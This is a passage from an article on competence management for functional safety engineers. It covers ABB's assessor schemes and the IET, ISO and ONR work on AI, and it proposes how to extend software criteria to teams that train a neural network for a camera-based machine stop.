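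Generowicz, who works for I&E Systems, writes that the Criteria have been "proved to work well in practice" but gives no figures. Generowicz also noted in 2013 that the Criteria had not yet spread widely outside the UK.

ABB is a much larger user. Nunns and Prew describe its programme to certify 18 centres around the world that build safety systems in *Safe and sound*. ABB based its competence management system on the 1999 version of the Criteria but defined its own three levels. Level 1 is the minimum for people who implement or test a system, level 2 for designers, and level 3 for reviewers. Project managers look up candidates in a database before they assign the work. Because ABB ties each level to particular tasks on a particular system, its ratings are more informative than "practitioner" alone.

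ABB later drew on the Criteria and the HSE guidance for a second scheme, for functional safety assessors at centres in 25 countries, which Nunns describes in *Functional Safety Assessments & IEC 61508*. Candidates need at least two years on safety projects and must provide evidence against seven core competencies. Those who reach a threshold become provisional assessors and take a three-day course. They spend two-thirds of the course in groups, assessing a real project to which the trainers have added errors and omissions. Experienced assessors then observe them on live assessments before ABB gives them full status. The scheme is expensive, but it tests the judgement that Generowicz says exams cannot test.

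There is little evidence that the Criteria were used beyond these two companies. Pilz's levels (knowledgeable, proficient and advanced) resemble those in the Criteria, and Anderson refers to the HSE guidance but never mentions the Criteria. Many schemes grade people by how much supervision they need, so the resemblance does not prove that Pilz based its levels on the Criteria.

Railways and defence have their own arrangements. ORR's *Industry staff competence*, from the British rail regulator, traces the railway's approach to staff competence back to the fatal collision at Clapham in December 1988. The collision led to a licensing scheme run by the Institution of Railway Signal Engineers, which Network Rail and London Underground still use for signalling staff. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 6 Personnel competence resources and training* tells defence organisations to map safety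 roles to the ministry's competency framework. No nuclear operator seems to have published an account of using the Criteria.

There also seems to be no study linking such schemes to fewer failures. The success stories come from the companies' own staff, and none compares failures before and after the scheme began. Such a comparison would be difficult because serious failures are rare. ABB also introduced its scheme alongside new procedures, audits and training, so it would be hard to separate their effects. Generowicz reports that multiple systematic failures lay behind at least 90% of 35 major incidents between 1987 and 2012. That is a good reason to care about competence, but it doesn't show whether assessing people against criteria prevents such failures.

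### How schemes go wrong

One participant in Sandom's 2014 mailing-list discussion had recently worked on a project where the customer wanted a competence process much like HSE's, and a panel scored people on project-specific competences. The participant thought this need not be a great burden, since anyone who interviews an engineer for a job already makes such judgements, and the assessment often just records them.

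The other project had a pile of CVs. Its safety case, the document that contains the argument that a system is safe, included little more about competence than a note that reviewers could see the CVs on request. As the participant pointed out, a CV doesn't show what somebody contributed to a project, and the pile gave no indication of which competences this project needed. A reviewer would therefore have had nothing to compare even excellent CVs with.

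Employers can also be put off before they start. The 61508 Association reports that people generally found the Code daunting. The Code's length is only part of the reason, because the association says many people feel the same about setting up a competence management system after reading the much shorter HSE guidance.

The IET published its much shorter *Guidance Framework for Competence Management* in 2022 to help such people get started. The IET describes it as a simple framework that organisations can adapt to their own needs or to a single project. It covers work from design and manufacture to maintenance, inspection and training. The IET launched it with a talk, *A New Framework for Competence Management* (2022), whose listed topics include competence levels, hazard and risk assessment, and the "responsible person". The association finds the framework less daunting than the Code, though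 nobody has reported how many employers have used it to set up a scheme.

The association advises just starting, then documenting, challenging and reviewing the scheme regularly. An employer could begin with the role in which a mistake would do the most harm, assess the people who hold it, and use what it learns to improve the criteria before moving on to the next role.

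## Applying the criteria to engineers who build AI-enabled systems

If a firm's product contains a neural network, the 2007 Criteria may not describe the role in which a mistake would do the most harm. They have a unit for people who write safety-related software, but none for people who collect data and train a model on it. The IET has since written about AI and safety in a publication separate from the Code.

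### What the IET asks for

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (IET, 2024) is a guide for non-specialist senior managers. Its working group included former HSE and nuclear inspectors, and the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory funded the guide.

The guide's short passage on competence calls for knowledge in four domains: security, AI technology, functional safety and the environment in which the system will operate. The employer should work out what level each role needs and verify that the people in it have reached that level. This applies to everyone who designs, develops, trains, deploys or operates the system. What users need to know varies widely. Some may have to understand the safety argument and the assumptions in the model, while others need to know only the limits on use, which the supplier can put in a manual.

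The IET warns that safety engineers and AI specialists have "rarely experienced the other's field", and says that the basic competence requirements of IEC 61508 apply to both. It is particularly concerned that lessons from past accidents may be so deeply embedded in an engineering discipline that nobody states them any more. A data scientist who joins from another industry can't learn those lessons from a specification. HSE raised a similar concern in 2007, that new staff may have the latest technical skills but be unfamiliar with an employer's safety culture.

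For competence management schemes, the IET's guide refers readers to the institution's 2021 code of practice on cyber security and safety, probably because the passage is in the chapter on security. The competence Code is not among the guide's 56 references, so the guide gives no instructions for applying it to AI.

The IET's 2024 remark in the guide that AI had achieved only "relatively low levels of narrow AI" (systems built for a single limited task) is out of date, since general-purpose models now write working software. The guide's advice on competence has dated less because it concerns what people need to know.

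The IET also suggests that where an AI assistant does a task that would require a human to pass a competence test, there may be a case for giving the assistant competence criteria, such as accuracy, and testing it regularly. The tests are a good idea, but the results belong with the evidence about the system. An employer that puts them in its competence records may forget who is responsible for the assistant's work.

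### Why conventional criteria fit a trained model badly

The software realisation unit (SSR) follows conventional development from requirement to code, so an assessor can ask which requirement a particular routine in the candidate's program serves.

This question has no good answer for a neural network. Its output depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the network gives the right answers for a set of examples. Engineers write the training program, and the IET accepts that they can assure it by conventional means. But the network's behaviour comes from the examples. Adelard, a safety consultancy that does research for Britain's nuclear regulator, explains in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) that it is often difficult or meaningless to trace a failure to a particular part of the model.

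Engineers design a conventional protection system by working out how the equipment could become dangerous. A model instead learns from data, and the IET notes that a dangerous state could never be allowed in normal use, so ordinary operating data won't contain examples of it. Engineers also can't collect those examples by putting workers in danger.

HSE's point about engine and suspension software applies even more strongly here. A conventional programmer who moves to neural networks encounters new kinds of failure as well as new methods. Similarly, someone who has trained excellent models to sort holiday photographs has probably never had to consider what happens to a person whom a model fails to detect.

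### An invented example: a camera that stops a machine

Suppose a manufacturer mounts a camera above a packaging machine. A neural network processes the images, and when it detects a person within two metres, a conventional controller stops the machine. The engineers train the network before delivery, and it doesn't learn in service. The manufacturer already assesses its programmers against the eleven SSR elements and wants to know how many of those elements it can use to assess the team that builds the network.

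| SSR element | Fit | What it would involve here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Interpret safety requirements | Carries over | Settling whether "person" includes someone crouching behind a pallet |
| 2. Turn requirements into a design | Needs rewriting | Specifying the data and model, and a conventional limit on what the model can do |
| 3. Analyse the design | Needs rewriting | Looking for scenes that differ from the training images |
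| 4. Write the code | Little to apply to | Writing only the training program and the software around the network |
| 5. Analyse the code | Little to apply to | Checking that same software, since the weights don't show whom the network will miss |
| 6. Specify the tests | Needs rewriting | Choosing images that the network has never seen |
| 7. Run the tests | Needs rewriting | Interpreting a rate of missed people |
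| 8. Know regulations and standards | Needs rewriting | Adding AI standards to the conventional ones |
| 9. Know the application domain | Carries over | Knowing how people behave around packaging machines |
| 10. Work in a team | Carries over | Working with data scientists |
| 11. Be open | Carries over | Reporting a disappointing test result |

Four elements carry over and five need rewriting. The other two, elements 4 and 5, barely apply to the network itself, but they apply in full to the controller that stops the machine, so the manufacturer can't drop them from the project.

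The testing elements need the most rewriting. The IET divides the inputs to a model into four groups: everything the software can accept, what it should receive in its intended use, what it may receive when something else has failed, and what an attacker might present. For the camera, the second group includes workers in ordinary clothes under factory lighting. The third includes pictures taken through a dirty lens, and the fourth might include a jacket with a pattern designed to fool the network. A candidate who has tested only the second group doesn't meet a properly rewritten element 6.

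Element 7 now requires some statistics. Suppose the team wants 95% confidence that the network misses fewer than one approach in 1,000. If its true miss rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of it detecting every worker in *n* independent test approaches would be 0.999ⁿ. This drops to 5% when *n* is about 3,000, so the team needs roughly 3,000 independent approaches with no misses. Three thousand frames of one worker on one afternoon would not be enough, because they are nearly identical and therefore not independent. An assessor could learn a lot about a candidate's competence by asking them to explain why those frames are insufficient.

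Even a test of that size would not be enough for many safety functions. The IET thinks testing alone is unlikely to demonstrate the failure rates that current functional safety standards require, and says developers will need other arguments, such as analysis. The rewritten criteria should therefore cover what a test result can't prove.

The manufacturer could also make safety depend less on the network. The IET expects that many systems will need a protective layer with fixed rules to keep the AI within safe limits. Here that could be a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the machine when someone breaks one. If the light curtain provides the main protection and the network only slows the machine earlier, the existing SSR criteria cover the most critical software. The team would still need to understand the network, because the IET warns that AI can make a conventional safety system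 act more often. If the network often missed people, for example, the light curtain would have to stop the machine more often.

### The work that has no element

Selecting and labelling the data is the largest gap. This work includes deciding which people, postures, clothes and lighting the training images should contain, and marking where the people are. The IET's example of bias is a system trained on people of one ethnicity that fails to identify others, in which case the machine here wouldn't stop for them. Labellers also make mistakes. Computer-generated images avoid manual labelling and can supply rare scenes, but they are only as realistic as the simulation that produced them. As evidence of competence, a practitioner could show a data specification they wrote, a check they made of other people's labels, and a gap in the data that they found and filled.

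Training is the second task that no element covers. A network can fit its training images so closely that it performs badly on new ones, a problem called overfitting. The team can detect this only if it keeps the test images separate, and the IET suggests also having different teams do the development and the testing. The assessor might ask a candidate why they chose one trained version over another, and whether anyone looked at the test images before choosing. If someone did, the test result is less reliable than it appears.

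The third is watching for drift, a gradual change in the data that reaches the model. In this factory it could come from winter coats, new lamps or an ageing camera. The Criteria have a unit for maintenance and modification, but its title suggests changes that somebody makes to the system, and drift can make the network unsafe even if nobody has changed it. The IET expects the developer to retrain and retest the model and update the safety argument before the system returns to service. The competent person needs to know what to measure and when to take the system out of use.

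Other units need additions too. The IET recommends including a data scientist in hazard studies, who may recognise failures that the other participants have never seen. The data scientist could join as a supervised practitioner in hazard and risk analysis, with a safety engineer checking the results. If the manufacturer buys a ready-made network, its procurement staff must be able to judge the supplier's claims about the training data. An independent safety assessor for the project would need similar knowledge.

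### Engineers who use AI to write conventional software

Language models can write much of the code for a product that contains no AI itself, and Adelard expects off-the-shelf products to contain more and more of this code. All eleven SSR elements apply to such a product, because the result is ordinary code that people can read and trace to requirements. But an engineer who accepts code from a model does less of element 4 and depends more on element 5, the analysis that should catch the model's mistakes.

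Assessors will also find it harder to tell whether a candidate wrote the work in their file. A tidy program used to be fair evidence that the candidate could write one. Now the assessor should ask the candidate to explain the program, or give them one with a planted fault and watch them look for it.

Skills may also fade with disuse. HSE is supporting ThinkSHARP, research into how handing mental work over to AI affects human performance in major hazard industries. In March 2026, HSE's *Health and safety updates* (2026) invited engineers and safety professionals to complete a survey on how they use AI tools to make decisions. Without waiting for the results, an employer can start reassessing code analysis skills more often among engineers who rely heavily on these tools.

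### What standards bodies and regulators said in 2025 and 2026

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, covers three situations: AI inside a safety function (the camera), a conventional safety function that protects people from AI-controlled equipment (the light curtain), and AI as a tool for developing safety functions (the AI-written code). An employer can use these categories to decide how far its existing criteria apply, since they fit the light curtain best and the camera worst.

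A technical report only gives information. ISO and IEC are turning this one into a technical specification, TS 22440, with requirements in part 1, guidance in part 2 and examples in part 3. BSI, the British standards body, says the reason for the project is that the general functional safety standards don't comprehensively address AI, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. The specification was due in 2026. Part 3 was still a committee draft, with further stages to go, when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

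DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project record from the German standards body, lists the scope of part 1 as terminology, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures. The scope doesn't mention competence, but part 1 may still include a clause on it. The record also states that engineers should use part 1 together with the applicable functional safety standards. For most employers that means IEC 61508 or a related standard, so the specification will add to the existing duty to show that people are competent.

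ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (PAS 8800) covers topics including data quality and completeness, measures to control failures, testing, and the evidence for a safety argument. An employer outside the car industry could still use these topics as a checklist when listing the activities that need criteria.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates Britain's nuclear sites, has gone into more detail about the skills people need. In a seven-month project, it worked with nuclear companies, AI experts and other regulators, including HSE, on two proposed uses of AI to interpret images. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) lists technical skills and competence among the main areas of learning. The participants concluded that a project needs specialist knowledge of AI combined with a deep understanding of the application, and that regulators need this combination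 as much as companies do. Operators should understand what the system is for, broadly how it works and how it fails.

ONR also found that the skills needed to assess a contractor's AI product are "currently limited within the nuclear sector", even though a nuclear company stays legally accountable for what it buys and must be able to assess it. This is a good argument for adding AI to the procurement unit as well as to SSR. ONR presents these as research findings, not as a formal regulatory position. Its list of documents that participants found informative includes the IET's guide to AI but no competence code.

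Adelard's research for ONR has the most detailed list of competences. It covers five kinds of literacy that operators of AI systems may need (digital, computational, AI and data, linguistic, and ethical), plus knowledge of the nuclear application. Adelard sets a high standard for this knowledge, which is that operators should in a sense be able to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. The list is useful for planning training, but it has no levels and doesn't specify what evidence would show that someone has the competence. It is also written for operators. An engineer who builds the packaging machine's camera needs far more than data literacy, and would hardly need linguistic literacy, which concerns language models.

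In its *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), Adelard lists defining operators' competences among eleven research priorities, and judges that AI standards are not yet mature enough to be a solid basis for assessing these systems.

HSE considers that existing law already covers AI, because the Health and Safety at Work etc Act sets goals without prescribing the technology. It plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27 on how the law applies, and hopes that AI risk will eventually stop being novel and that employers will manage it like any other risk. Its position statement doesn't cover the competence of the engineers who build AI systems. These engineers already work in industries that HSE regulates. Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health* describes an HSE study of about 250 cases of AI in development or use, and one of the study's four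 main areas is the control of equipment and process plant.

It is not known whether any AI developer uses the Code. The detailed public accounts of the Criteria come from I&E Systems and ABB and concern conventional safety systems. If an AI supplier says its staff meet the Code, the client should ask whether the assessments covered any of the work on data.

### Extending the criteria or writing new ones

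One reason to extend the existing criteria is that the people who work on the packaging machine's controller, stop circuit and hazard analysis still need the same competence as before. If the AI team has a separate scheme, nobody may check whether its members understand the hazard that the rest of the project is trying to control. That would preserve the division between the two disciplines that the IET warns about. An employer that extends its scheme can also keep its procedures, its records and many of its assessors. The Code presents its activities and criteria as examples, so employers can extend them.

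However, stretching a criterion to cover AI work can mislead. If an employer counts model training as "writing code", a data scientist could become an SSR practitioner without being able to write safe control software, and a conventional programmer who already has that rating would appear qualified to train a network. Rae's objection to the levels applies here too, because the rating doesn't show which task a person can do. New criteria would avoid this problem, but methods for assuring AI are still changing, and an employer could spend a year on detailed criteria that the finished TS 22440 contradicts.

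The employer would do better to keep one scheme and add a unit to it. The unit would cover data selection and labelling, model training, and monitoring for drift, and would have its own code to distinguish it from SSR. The five SSR elements that need rewriting would get a second version for trained models, and the employer would record which version each person had met. The employer could keep the new criteria short at first and review them when part 1 of TS 22440 and HSE's guidance appear.

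Few people know both safety engineering and AI well, so it will be difficult to find someone to assess the first candidates. Two assessors could share the job. A safety engineer would judge whether the candidate understands the consequences of a missed person, and an AI specialist would judge the data and the training. They should interview the candidate together, because the most revealing questions involve both fields, such as how many missed people in the test set would be too many, and why.
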